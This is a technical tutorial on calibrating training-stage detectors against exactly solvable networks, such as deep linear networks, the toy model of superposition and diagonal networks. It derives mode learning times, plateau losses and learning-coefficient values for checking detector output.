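# Calibrating training-stage detectors against exactly solved neural networks

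## What it means to test a stage detector against a solved model

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. The average loss of a large network usually falls smoothly, but individual abilities often improve unevenly. Some barely change for a long stretch and then appear within a short window. Researchers therefore describe training as a series of stages, and a stage detector is any statistic or procedure that marks when training passes from one stage to the next. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that safety researchers want such a tool because tests on an earlier copy of a model offer limited assurance about the final one if a dangerous capability can appear after a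 little extra training.

A detector takes the record of a training run and outputs a list of times. The record contains the losses and usually a set of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The crudest detectors look for a bump in the slope of the loss curve. Others track a score for one capability, or fit a hidden Markov model to a collection of training statistics, treating the run as switching between a few unobserved states.

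Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a more elaborate detector in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a language model of about 3 million parameters and, at each checkpoint, estimated its learning coefficient, a measure (defined below) of how much room the weights have to move without raising the loss. They smoothed the curve of these estimates, took its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the slope came close enough to zero. These boundaries divided training into five stages.

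Hoogland and colleagues checked their stage boundaries by looking for other changes in the same periods, and found them for most of the stages. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer phrases, and then developed a circuit that continues patterns from earlier in the text. These matches are fair evidence that the boundaries are not arbitrary, but they do not show whether a boundary belongs a thousand steps earlier or whether the detector missed a stage that nobody thought to look for. A stage with no matching change might be a false alarm or an undiscovered development. Barez and colleagues call the evidence for this kind of detection largely retrospective, since researchers match the boundaries to known events after the run has ended. They also point out that behaviour and internal mechanism need not change together, so for a large network it may be unclear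 which moment would count as the true boundary.

Testing a stage detector first on a solved model lets us compare its output with a known answer. A solved model is a network for which some property of training, such as the time of a transition or the loss on a plateau, can be derived exactly. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compare the benefit to experimental physics: known values give strong feedback on a measuring procedure, and the lessons carry over to cases without known values.

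### The two solved models

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, y = W_N···W₂W₁x, with no nonlinearity between them. The product of these matrices is itself a matrix, so the network can compute only what a single matrix can, but its training dynamics are nonlinear. The smallest case has two weights a and b, output abx and target sx. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to b(s − ab), and b at a rate proportional to a(s − ab). Both rates are tiny while the weights are near zero. As the weights grow, they speed each other up, until ab approaches s and the shrinking error slows them down. The learning curve is therefore S-shaped, even though the function stays linear in x throughout training.

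Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that a large two-matrix network splits into independent copies of this small system if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the structure of the task. Each copy is a mode, one singular direction of the input-output map to be learned. Its singular value s measures how strongly the data link the mode's input pattern to its output pattern. The mode strength u (here the product ab) rises from a small starting value u₀ to s. Modes with larger s rise first, because the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to s.

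The toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a small nonlinear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through fewer dimensions. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Since the model has more input features than hidden dimensions, several features must share directions, which is called superposition. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for the model's loss when only one feature is active at a time. Its main experiments use six features and two hidden dimensions, so the columns of W are six arrows in a plane. At some of the points where the gradient of the loss is zero, the arrows form regular polygons, called k-gons.

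### Gradient flow, plateaus and saddles

The exact learning times hold for gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The weights θ then change smoothly according to dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), and k real steps of size η correspond to a flow time of about kη. Practical training uses finite steps and computes each from a random batch of data. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that the noise from random batches left the order of the stages unchanged in a six-layer linear network but made the modes take longer to learn. Some of the gap between the calculated time and the time a detector reports may therefore come from the training run rather than from detector error.

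The path is like that of a marble moving down a mountainside through thick syrup. The marble has no momentum, so its speed depends only on the steepness of the ground. It comes down a ridge towards a pass between two peaks, where the ground is level and it almost stops. But it is slightly to one side of the ridge line, and that offset grows until the marble slides into the valley. Lower down it meets another pass.

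The pass is a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but from which the loss can still fall in some direction. A plateau is a period of nearly constant loss while the weights stay near a saddle. Training follows saddle-to-saddle dynamics when the weights stay near a series of saddles, each with lower loss than the last, and move quickly between them. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows this pattern in linear, convolutional and attention-based networks.

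Jacot, Ged and colleagues introduced the name in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021). They trained a four-layer linear network from small random weights to recover a rank-3 matrix and saw three plateaus, one each for the saddle at the origin, a rank-1 saddle and a rank-2 saddle. They proved only the first passage, from the origin to a rank-1 saddle, and conjectured the rest. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving this for the whole of training remains an open problem, especially in deeper networks. Saxe and colleagues avoid the difficulty by choosing starting weights from which the modes never interact, so the times their solution gives are exact for those weights and approximate for random ones.

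Larger starting weights can remove the stages. Jacot and colleagues show that a wide linear network with such weights starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, and that for suitable loss functions the loss then decays exponentially. Such a run is a useful control because a sound detector should find no stages in it.

### The learning coefficient and its estimator

The detector of Hoogland and colleagues relies on the learning coefficient λ, which describes the shape of the loss around a point, and does not use modes or saddles. For a minimum w*, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks to zero, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. (Researchers call λ the *local* learning coefficient when w* is a particular point, and keep the plain name for the smallest value over all global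 minima.) A lower λ means a more degenerate minimum, with a larger V(ε) at small ε.

Furman and Lau illustrate the definition with two losses that each have two parameters but differ in λ. For L = w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. For L = w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, and the low-loss points form a cross around them. Inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the area of that cross is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while the cross has an area of 0.76 in a square of area 4.

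Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a network with many weights. The standard estimator samples weights near w* and records how far the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ( E[L(w)] − L(w*) ), with β = 1/log n.

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss over them. The expectation E is over weights w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The first term in the exponent makes weights with low loss more likely, and the second keeps the sampler near w*, with a strength γ that the user chooses.

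The formula follows from the volume law. If volume grows as ε^λ, the sampler meets an excess loss of ε with probability proportional to ε^(λ−1)·exp(−nβε), ignoring the holding term. This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. Furman and Lau print the prefactor as 1/β where this argument requires β, and their version gives a value too large by a factor of (log n)². The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small batches and adds random noise to each. Small batches make it fast enough for large networks, but remove the formal guarantee that the samples are unbiased.

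Another difficulty for stage detection is that the definition of λ assumes a minimum, but the plateaus of interest lie at saddles. There, a sampler can find weights with lower loss than w*, which lowers the estimate, sometimes below zero. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at their most degenerate points, although the estimates still ranked the points correctly. Furman and Lau avoid the problem in linear networks by replacing the training labels with the network's own current outputs. The current weights then fit the data perfectly, so they are a global minimum at which λ has a known value.

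### Three kinds of exact answer

An exact answer can be a time, a loss level or a learning coefficient. We can check the detector's final output against an exact time. An exact loss level identifies the plateau that a run has reached, so we can tell whether the detector missed a stage or the run never entered it. With an exact learning coefficient, we can check λ̂ before using it to draw boundaries. Checking the estimate separately from the final output matters for a detector like that of Hoogland and colleagues, which can fail because of a poor estimate or a poor rule for turning good estimates into boundaries.

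| Exact answer | Deep linear network | Toy model of superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Learning time of each mode, under gradient flow from suitable starting weights | None under gradient descent |
| Loss level | Loss on each plateau | Loss at each known critical point |
| Learning coefficient | Formula in the layer widths and the rank of the learned map | Values for some critical points |

The toy model's column gives no exact time for a transition during training. Chen and colleagues predict a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 training examples, but that figure is a number of examples, not training steps. It applies to Bayesian inference, in which probability shifts between solutions as the amount of data grows. They never observed gradient descent making that switch. For gradient descent, they define a transition only as being near one critical point at some time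 and near another later, with no critical point between. The toy model can still test whether a detector finds the right plateaus in the right order.

*From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for samplers, notes that the coefficient λ in a deep linear network always equals half the local codimension, the number of dimensions by which the set of optimal weights falls short of the whole space. For networks in general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For example, the minima of the loss w₁²w₂⁴ form two crossing lines of codimension 1, so the bound is 1/2, but λ is 1/4. An estimator could therefore pass every test on deep linear networks without being tested on a case where λ is below the bound.

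A mode rises gradually, so even with an exact solution, the time of its transition depends on a convention. A natural choice is to place the boundary at the half-rise time, when u reaches s/2, and to measure errors in units of the transition width, the time u takes to go from 10% to 90% of s. A detector may also mark a different event. The rule of Hoogland and colleagues places boundaries where the curve is flat, so on a deep linear network with well-separated modes, a perfect version of it would mark points between half-rise times. Scoring those points against the half-rise times would count correct marks as errors.

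The test then runs in this order:

1. Choose a deep linear network, with data and starting weights that satisfy the conditions of the exact solution, and calculate the half-rise time and transition width of each mode.
2. Calculate the loss and the learning coefficient on each plateau, and do the same for the toy model's critical points where formulas exist.
3. If the detector uses λ̂, check the estimator at fixed weights with a known λ, and settle the sampler's settings there.
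4. Fix the detector's thresholds and the event it is supposed to mark, run it over whole training runs without access to the exact times, and count missed boundaries, false alarms and timing errors.
5. Bring back random starting weights, finite steps and batch noise one at a time, and measure how far the run itself departs from the exact solution before blaming the detector.
6. Ask which of the results should carry over to nonlinear networks.

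## Calculating when a deep linear network learns each mode

In a two-matrix linear network, the half-rise time of a mode depends only on the mode's target s, its starting strength u₀ and the learning rate, provided the data and the starting weights meet three conditions. These conditions allow Saxe and colleagues to derive the formula for this time by splitting one matrix equation into many scalar ones.

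### From two matrices to separate modes

The network computes W₂W₁x, and training lowers half the squared error, summed over the examples. Everything the training run needs to know about the data fits in two matrices. Σxx is the sum of xxᵀ over the examples and records how the inputs correlate with one another. Σyx is the sum of yxᵀ and records how the outputs correlate with the inputs. Gradient flow then follows

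τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)W₁ᵀ

where t counts training steps and τ is one over the learning rate. (Setting τ = 1 turns t into flow time.) The bracket holds the correlation that the network has not yet learned. Each matrix changes in proportion to that remainder multiplied by the other matrix.

The first condition is whitened inputs, meaning that Σxx is the identity matrix. Preprocessing can arrange this exactly. Σyx is then the only part of the data that matters, and its singular value decomposition, Σyx = USVᵀ, splits it into the modes: the columns of V are their input patterns, the columns of U are their output patterns, and the diagonal of S holds their singular values. Written in terms of these patterns, the weights give each mode α two vectors. One, a_α, holds the weights from the mode's input pattern to the hidden units, and the other, b_α, holds the weights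 from the hidden units to its output pattern. The mode strength is their dot product, and a_α changes according to

τ da_α/dt = (s_α − a_α·b_α) b_α − Σ (a_α·b_γ) b_γ, with the sum over all other modes γ.

The equation for b_α has the same form. Through the first term, the two vectors of a mode make each other grow until their product reaches s_α. The sum makes modes compete if they use overlapping sets of hidden units, which is why Saxe and colleagues could not solve the equations from arbitrary starting weights.

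The second condition, an aligned start, removes the competition by giving each mode its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to all the others. Every dot product in the sum is then zero. The remaining term only lengthens a_α and b_α along the direction they already have, so the sum stays zero for the rest of training. Setting W₁ = RDVᵀ and W₂ = UDRᵀ gives such a start, where R is any orthogonal matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with small positive entries.

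Each mode now behaves like the two-weight network with output abx, where a and b are the lengths of its two vectors. The product u = ab changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u)/τ. The difference a² − b² never changes under gradient flow, so weights that start equal stay equal. This is the third condition, a balanced start, and the recipe above satisfies it because both matrices use the same D. With a = b, the sum a² + b² is 2u, and the equation closes on itself:

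τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

A modest imbalance between the starting weights mainly changes when the mode is learned. While both weights are small, their sum grows exponentially and their difference shrinks, so the mode's later course is nearly that of a balanced start with u₀ = ((a₀ + b₀)/2)². With s = 5 and τ = 1, starting weights of 0.1 and 0.01 have a product of 0.001 but behave like a balanced start at 0.003. The half-rise therefore comes about 0.11 earlier than it would from a balanced start at 0.001, a shift of a quarter of the transition width. A large imbalance also changes the shape of the curve. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) gives exact two-matrix solutions for starts in which the imbalance is the same in every hidden direction. These solutions range from S-shaped curves to nearly exponential ones, which occur when the network's internal representations hardly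 change.

### The learning curve of one mode

Separating the variables and integrating gives the time a mode needs to grow from u₀ to u:

t = (τ/2s) ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ].

Solving for u gives the S-shaped curve

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ)).

Setting u = s/2 gives the half-rise time, (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1). Subtracting the time when u reaches 10% of s from the time when it reaches 90% gives the transition width, (τ/2s) ln 81, or 2.197τ/s. The width does not depend on u₀, so a smaller u₀ delays the transition without changing how gradual it is. Dividing u₀ by ten delays the half-rise by only 1.15τ/s, about half the transition width.

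A mode's transition appears slightly earlier in the loss curve. The mode contributes (s − u)²/2 to the loss, and that contribution falls fastest at u = s/3, before the half-rise at u = s/2. A perfect detector of peaks in the slope of the loss would therefore mark an isolated mode 0.16 transition widths before its half-rise. Because this offset is known exactly, the scoring rule should correct for it rather than count it as a timing error.

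The formula also extends to inputs with unequal variances, as long as the input directions of the modes are uncorrelated. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019) solve this case in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*. If the inputs have variance v along a mode's input pattern, the mode rises to s/v instead of s, and the half-rise time becomes (τ/2s) ln(s/(v·u₀) − 1). The variance appears only inside the logarithm because early growth depends on how strongly input and output correlate and hardly at all on the input's variance.

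### Five modes that overlap

Suppose a task has five modes with targets 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, all starting at u₀ = 0.001, and let τ = 1.

| Target s | Half-rise time | Transition width | From 10% to 90% of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.63 to 1.07 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.55 | 0.76 to 1.31 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.73 | 0.97 to 1.70 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.10 | 1.35 to 2.45 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 2.20 | 2.35 to 4.55 |

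The half-rise times are exact and all different, but the transitions overlap. The first two half-rises are 0.19 apart, less than half the width of either transition. When the strongest mode is halfway to its target, the second has reached 19% of its own. Between t = 0.97 and t = 1.07, three modes are in transition at once. Even the last two transitions, whose half-rises are 1.55 apart, overlap slightly.

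The loss curve shows little of this structure. The loss starts at 27.5 and would pause at 15, 7, 2.5 and 0.5 if the modes were well separated. In the actual solution, the slope of the loss has only two peaks, one near t = 0.8 that covers four modes and one near t = 3.1 that covers the weakest. A detector of such peaks would report two boundaries out of five, and adjusting its thresholds would not recover the other three. A fair test therefore has to establish how close together transitions can be before they merge in the model's loss curve, and only then count missed boundaries.

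Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, call the learning of two modes incremental if the stronger one nearly reaches its target before the weaker one has moved much, with "nearly" and "much" as fractions that the user picks. With 90% and 10%, by the formula above, the learning of modes 5 and 4 is incremental only if u₀ is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ or less. This requires starting weights of about 0.00007 in each matrix and delays the first half-rise from 0.85 to 2.09. They prove that for two matrices the largest u₀ that meets the criterion shrinks exponentially in 1/(r − 1), where r is the ratio of the two targets. Their bounds on this value are too loose for setting up an experiment (for this pair they are about 10⁻⁴² and 7 × 10⁻⁵), so it is better to solve the condition numerically.

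Spreading the targets is usually easier than shrinking the weights. At u₀ = 0.001, targets of 5, 2.5, 1.2 and 0.5 all separate by the same criterion. The crowded version is still useful for measuring how a detector behaves as two transitions merge, because the true distance between them is known at every setting.

### How depth changes the wait

The derivation extends to N matrices if the output patterns of each matrix line up with the input patterns of the next. Each mode then has N weights, one per matrix. If they all start at the same value a, they stay equal, the mode strength is u = aᴺ, and each weight changes at the rate aᴺ⁻¹(s − aᴺ)/τ. The chain rule turns this into

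τ du/dt = N u^(2−2/N) (s − u),

which reduces to the earlier equation at N = 2. Saxe and colleagues print N_l − 1 where N stands here, because they count layers of neurons instead of matrices.

Depth matters most at the beginning. While u is far below s, each weight grows at a rate of about s·aᴺ⁻¹/τ. With two matrices, the rate is proportional to the weight itself, so every doubling takes equally long and the wait grows with the number of doublings, a logarithm. With three matrices, the rate is proportional to the square of the weight. The first doubling is then the slowest and takes half of the entire wait. Integrating for any N above 2 gives

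wait ≈ τ / ((N − 2) s a₀ᴺ⁻²) = (τ / ((N − 2) s)) · u₀^(−(1−2/N)).

The wait therefore grows as u₀^(−1/3) for three matrices and u₀^(−1/2) for four, and the exponent approaches −1 as depth increases. Dividing u₀ by a thousand makes the wait about ten times as long in a three-matrix network, but only 0.69 time units longer in a two-matrix network with s = 5.

This long wait helps calibration because it separates the modes in time. With three matrices, the same five targets and the same u₀ = 0.001, the half-rise times become 1.90, 2.37, 3.14, 4.66 and 9.14. No two of the 10%-to-90% intervals overlap, and the slope of the loss has five peaks. Modes 5 and 4 separate at any u₀ below about 0.004, whereas two matrices required 4 × 10⁻⁹. Gissin and colleagues prove more generally that with three or more matrices, the largest workable u₀ shrinks only as a power of r − 1. A three-matrix network is therefore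 the better choice for a first test of whether a detector can count stages.

The comparison depends on whether the networks start with the same product or the same weights. A product of 0.001 means weights of 0.032 in a two-matrix network but 0.1 in a three-matrix one. If the three-matrix network also started with weights of 0.032, its first half-rise would come at 6.2. At a fixed product, very deep networks are not slower in flow time, because the factor N in the growth rate eventually dominates. Training in finite steps removes that gain, since the largest stable learning rate falls roughly as 1/N. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, from an aligned start with u₀ = 0.001 and with the learning rate tuned at each depth. The number of steps levelled off as depth grew, and the best learning rate fell as the theory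 predicts.

The number of layers that start small determines how the wait grows as their initial scale shrinks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) analyzes networks whose first r layers start at a small scale ε and whose other layers start at scale one. As ε shrinks, the time to leave the first saddle does not grow for r = 1, grows as ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as ε^(−(r−2)) for r of 3 or more. The total depth affects only the constants. The paper proves this for networks with smooth nonlinearities and a single output, but the weight equation above gives the same exponents for an aligned linear mode. A ten-matrix test network with only two small matrices should therefore have a wait that grows logarithmically.

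### From flow time to training steps

With τ = 1, the formulas give flow time, and dividing by the learning rate gives the step number. At a learning rate of 0.001, the five modes of the two-matrix example reach their half-rises after about 852, 1,037, 1,334, 1,900 and 3,453 steps. This conversion has two places where it is easy to lose a factor of two or a much larger one.

One is the normalization of the loss. A constant in front of the loss multiplies the gradient and so divides every time. Saxe and colleagues, Gidel and colleagues and Dominé and colleagues all work with half the squared error, whereas Gissin and colleagues divide by an extra power of the depth to make networks of different depths comparable. Software libraries often average over the outputs as well as the examples. For the mode with s = 5 and u₀ = 0.001, the same network gives four different answers:

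| Loss per example | Equation for two matrices | Half-rise time |
|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | du/dt = 2u(s − u) | 0.85 |
| Squared error without the half | du/dt = 4u(s − u) | 0.43 |
| Squared error averaged over 5 outputs | du/dt = 0.8u(s − u) | 2.13 |
| Normalization of Gissin and colleagues | du/dt = u(s − u) | 1.70 |

Mixing sums and averages over the examples can also make the calculated learning times wrong. Saxe and colleagues define Σxx and Σyx as sums, and Dominé and colleagues define them as averages. Either definition works if the loss, the whitening and the singular values all use it. If Σxx is whitened as an average over 1,000 examples but the network is trained on the summed loss, it learns every mode 1,000 times faster than calculated.

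The initial scale can also be misread. In the formulas here, u₀ is the product of the weights. If 0.001 is instead the size of each weight, then u₀ is 10⁻⁶ for two matrices, and the first half-rise moves from 0.85 to 1.54. For three matrices, u₀ is 10⁻⁹, and the half-rise moves from 1.90 to about 200. The same confusion appears in the published formulas. Gidel and colleagues show that if time is measured in units of δ, where e^(−δ) is the initial scale, each learning curve becomes a step at time 1/s as δ grows. Their theorem gives e^(−δ) as the starting value of the product, but the step falls at 1/s only if e^(−δ) is the scale of each matrix. If the product starts at e^(−δ), the step falls at 1/(2s).

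A short simulation of a single mode with the actual training code catches all of these mistakes. If the measured half-rise time differs from the formula by a simple factor, such as 2 or the number of outputs, the convention is wrong. Smaller, less regular differences suggest finite steps, gradient noise or a misaligned start.

### What carries over to random starting weights

Real training runs start from random weights, which are neither aligned nor exactly balanced. Jacot and colleagues work out how small these weights must be for the stages to appear. They draw each weight with variance w^(−γ), where w is the width of the hidden layers, and calculate how the distances from the starting point to the nearest saddle and the nearest global minimum change as w grows. For γ above 1, the distance to the saddle shrinks as w^(−(γ−1)/2), while the distance to the minimum stays roughly constant.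 At γ = 1 neither distance shrinks, and for γ below 1 the starting weights are large enough to remove the stages in wide networks. In their simulations of four-matrix networks, plateaus grew longer with width when γ was above 1. At γ = 1 plateaus still appeared, but they were about as long at width 1,000 as at width 100. They observed three plateaus in a network of width 100 with γ = 2, where the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01.

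In their theorem on the first passage, Jacot and colleagues fix the width and multiply one random start by a factor α that goes to zero. They assume that the task has a single strongest mode. Every such run then follows the path of a network with one unit per hidden layer, apart from a rotation of the hidden layers that leaves the network's output unchanged. The proof covers almost every random start for up to three matrices. For more than three, it guarantees this result only with a probability of at least one half, because they could not rule out that the run gets stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it. They conjecture that runs never get stuck this way in practice.

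The path leaves the origin at exactly the rate that the balanced equation gives for the strongest mode. The random start therefore determines when the first mode departs, and in the limit of small α the rest of its transition follows a fixed curve. The departure time is known only roughly. It is of order ln(1/α) for two matrices and α^(−(N−2)) for more, which matches the formulas above but without their constants.

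Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the run also escapes each later saddle along the fastest path, but they name two gaps in the argument. First, the random start guarantees a typical direction of departure from the origin, but the run might approach the next saddle from an unfavourable direction and stay there. Second, in deeper networks the loss curves upward in some directions around the later saddles, unlike at the origin, and the proof does not cover saddles of that shape. The conjecture also gives no formula for when the later escapes happen, so for a detector test it supports only the expected order of the stages and the loss on each plateau.

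### Diagonal networks, where the whole sequence is known

According to *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025), researchers have proved saddle-to-saddle dynamics for diagonal linear networks and, under assumptions about the data, for some two-layer networks. The diagonal case is especially useful for calibration because the theory predicts every jump even when the parts of the task interact. A two-layer diagonal linear network predicts y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each coefficient βᵢ is the product of its own two weights. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) start one weight of each pair at √2·α and the other at zero. They show that under gradient flow, as α goes to zero, the coefficients become step functions of time measured in units of ln(1/α). The coefficients stay at one saddle,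 jump to the next, and finally reach the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. The result requires only a technical condition on the data, which continuous random inputs satisfy with probability 1.

The prediction comes from an algorithm that keeps a running total for each coefficient. The total adds up, over time, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to that coefficient, and it always stays between −1 and 1. A coefficient near zero grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its gradient, so the total measures how far it has come from its tiny starting value, and at +1 or −1 it is large enough to matter. The algorithm repeats three steps:

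1. At the current saddle, calculate the gradient, which stays constant as long as the coefficients do.
2. Find the moment at which the next total reaches +1 or −1. This is the jump time.
3. Minimize the loss over the coefficients whose totals sit at a limit, allowing only non-negative values at +1 and non-positive values at −1, and keep the others at zero. The result is the next saddle.

When the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the coefficients switch on one at a time, each at 1/|βᵢ| in the rescaled clock, where βᵢ is its final value. This agrees with the half-rise formula for two matrices, because the starting weights correspond to u₀ = α²/2, and (1/2s) ln(2s/α²) approaches ln(1/α)/s as α shrinks. Pesme and Flammarion prove that these times are still approximately correct when the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the true coefficients are few and well separated in size.

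Correlated inputs produce sequences that no list of independent modes would suggest. Pesme and Flammarion give an example with two coefficients whose final values are −0.2 and 2. Let the inputs have variances 1 and 0.1 and covariance 0.2. (Their printed matrix has −0.2 in place of 0.1, which is impossible for a variance, and 0.1 is the value that reproduces their saddles.) The algorithm then gives three jumps:

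| Time in units of ln(1/α) | Coefficients | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | (0, 0) | 0.14 |
| 5 to 6.67 | (0.2, 0) | 0.12 |
| 6.67 to 23.3 | (0, 1.6) | 0.012 |
| After 23.3 | (−0.2, 2) | 0 |

The first coefficient switches on with the wrong sign, switches off when the second one appears, and returns much later with the right sign. The return takes so long because the coefficient's total has to move from +1 to −1. At α = 10⁻⁴ the jumps come at flow times of about 46, 61 and 215. The example tests a detector in two ways that the five-mode network cannot. The first jump lowers the loss by only a seventh, so a threshold tuned to large drops will miss it. At the second jump the loss falls tenfold but the number of active coefficients stays at one, so a detector that only counts active coefficients will miss that jump.

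These times are exact only in the limit. Pesme and Flammarion give no bound on the error at a finite α, and in their experiments the agreement worsened quickly after each saddle. A test at a practical α should therefore take the order of the saddles and their losses from the algorithm, and the jump times from a simulation of the same network with small time steps.

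## Calculating the learning coefficient on each plateau

At each saddle that a deep linear network visits after starting from small weights, the learning coefficient λ depends only on the layer widths and on how many modes the network has learned. After the network has learned k modes, the product of its weight matrices has rank k, so we can calculate the λ we expect at every saddle before training starts. Some transitions leave λ unchanged, so we can't expect a detector that relies on λ̂ to find them.

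### A saddle as its own truth

The volume law fails at a saddle because some nearby weights have a lower loss than the saddle, so they stay within the tolerance ε however small ε becomes. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes more generally that singular learning theory, the branch of statistics from which λ comes, applies directly only at the global minimum.

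When Furman and Lau relabel the data with the network's own outputs, they in effect treat its current function as the truth. Let B be the matrix that the network computes at the saddle, and replace the loss of the task with

K(W) = ‖W_N···W₂W₁ − B‖².

K is zero at the saddle and never negative, so the volume law applies. If the inputs are whitened, the expected squared error on the new labels is exactly K. If the inputs are correlated but still vary in every direction, the error lies between two positive constant multiples of K, so λ is unchanged.

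The calculation no longer involves the task's targets. At a saddle, λ measures how much room the weights have to move while the network computes nearly the same function, and it is equal at any two saddles of the same rank that training reaches in this way. In the five-mode example, a network that had somehow learned modes 2 and 1 first would have the same λ as one that had learned modes 5 and 4. A detector based on λ alone can therefore at best count stages, and identifying them requires other evidence.

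### The formula and its symbols

The exact values come from a theorem of 2024, which Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates. It gives the smallest λ among all weight settings that compute a given matrix B. For N matrices with layer widths H₀ (the inputs), H₁ and so on up to H_N (the outputs), and a matrix B of rank r,

λ = (r(H₀ + H_N) − r²)/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) + (ΣΔ)²/(4ℓ) − Σ(Δ²)/4.

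Each layer has an excess width Δ = H − r, the number of units left over if r of them carry B. The sums run over a subset of ℓ + 1 layers, always the narrowest ones. The whole number a is

a = ΣΔ − (⌈ΣΔ/ℓ⌉ − 1)ℓ,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This is the remainder when ℓ divides ΣΔ, except that a equals ℓ instead of 0 when the division is exact.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, give a simple way to find the subset. They sort the excess widths from smallest to largest and number them from 0. Then ℓ is the largest number for which the widths numbered 0 to ℓ add up to at least ℓ times the width numbered ℓ. If all layers are equally wide, the subset contains every layer, and ℓ is the number of matrices.

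Two published statements contain slips that can produce the wrong λ when layer widths are unequal. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi write the rule for raw widths and refer back to it in their final theorem, where it should use excess widths. In a 5-9-5 network at rank 4, the raw widths would include the hidden layer in the subset and give λ = 11.5. The excess widths 1, 5 and 1 exclude it and give the correct 12.5. *From Global to Local* states one of Aoyagi's conditions only for the widest excluded layer, although it must hold for every excluded layer. For widths 5-6-20-5 at rank 0, the weaker condition allows two subsets, one giving 12.5 and the other the correct 10.5. Neither slip affects that benchmark, because its widths are all equal.

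The first term of the formula is half the number of independent values needed to specify a matrix of rank r. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that the rest of the problem reduces to a smaller network, with widths Δ, whose matrices must multiply to zero. The remaining terms are half the smallest number of independent conditions that make this product zero. They include the correction a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) because the ranks of the matrices must be whole numbers. The whole expression is therefore half the codimension of the set of weights that compute B. Aoyagi's 2025 paper adds biases, which raise λ by half the number of outputs at every rank, so the steps between levels stay the same.

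The theorem also gives the multiplicity θ = a(ℓ − a) + 1, which determines the logarithmic factor in the full volume law:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(θ−1).

(Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi omit the + 1, which would make the multiplicity zero whenever ℓ divides ΣΔ. The smallest possible value is 1.)

### The 5-5-5 network

Consider the two-matrix network for the five-mode task, with five inputs, five hidden units and five outputs. At rank 0 all three excess widths are 5, so ℓ = 2, ΣΔ = 15 and a = 1. The formula gives 0 + 1/8 + 225/8 − 75/4 = 9.5. The same calculation at the other ranks gives:

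| Rank r | Excess width Δ | ΣΔ | a | λ | Multiplicity θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 10.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 11.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 12.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12.5 | 1 |

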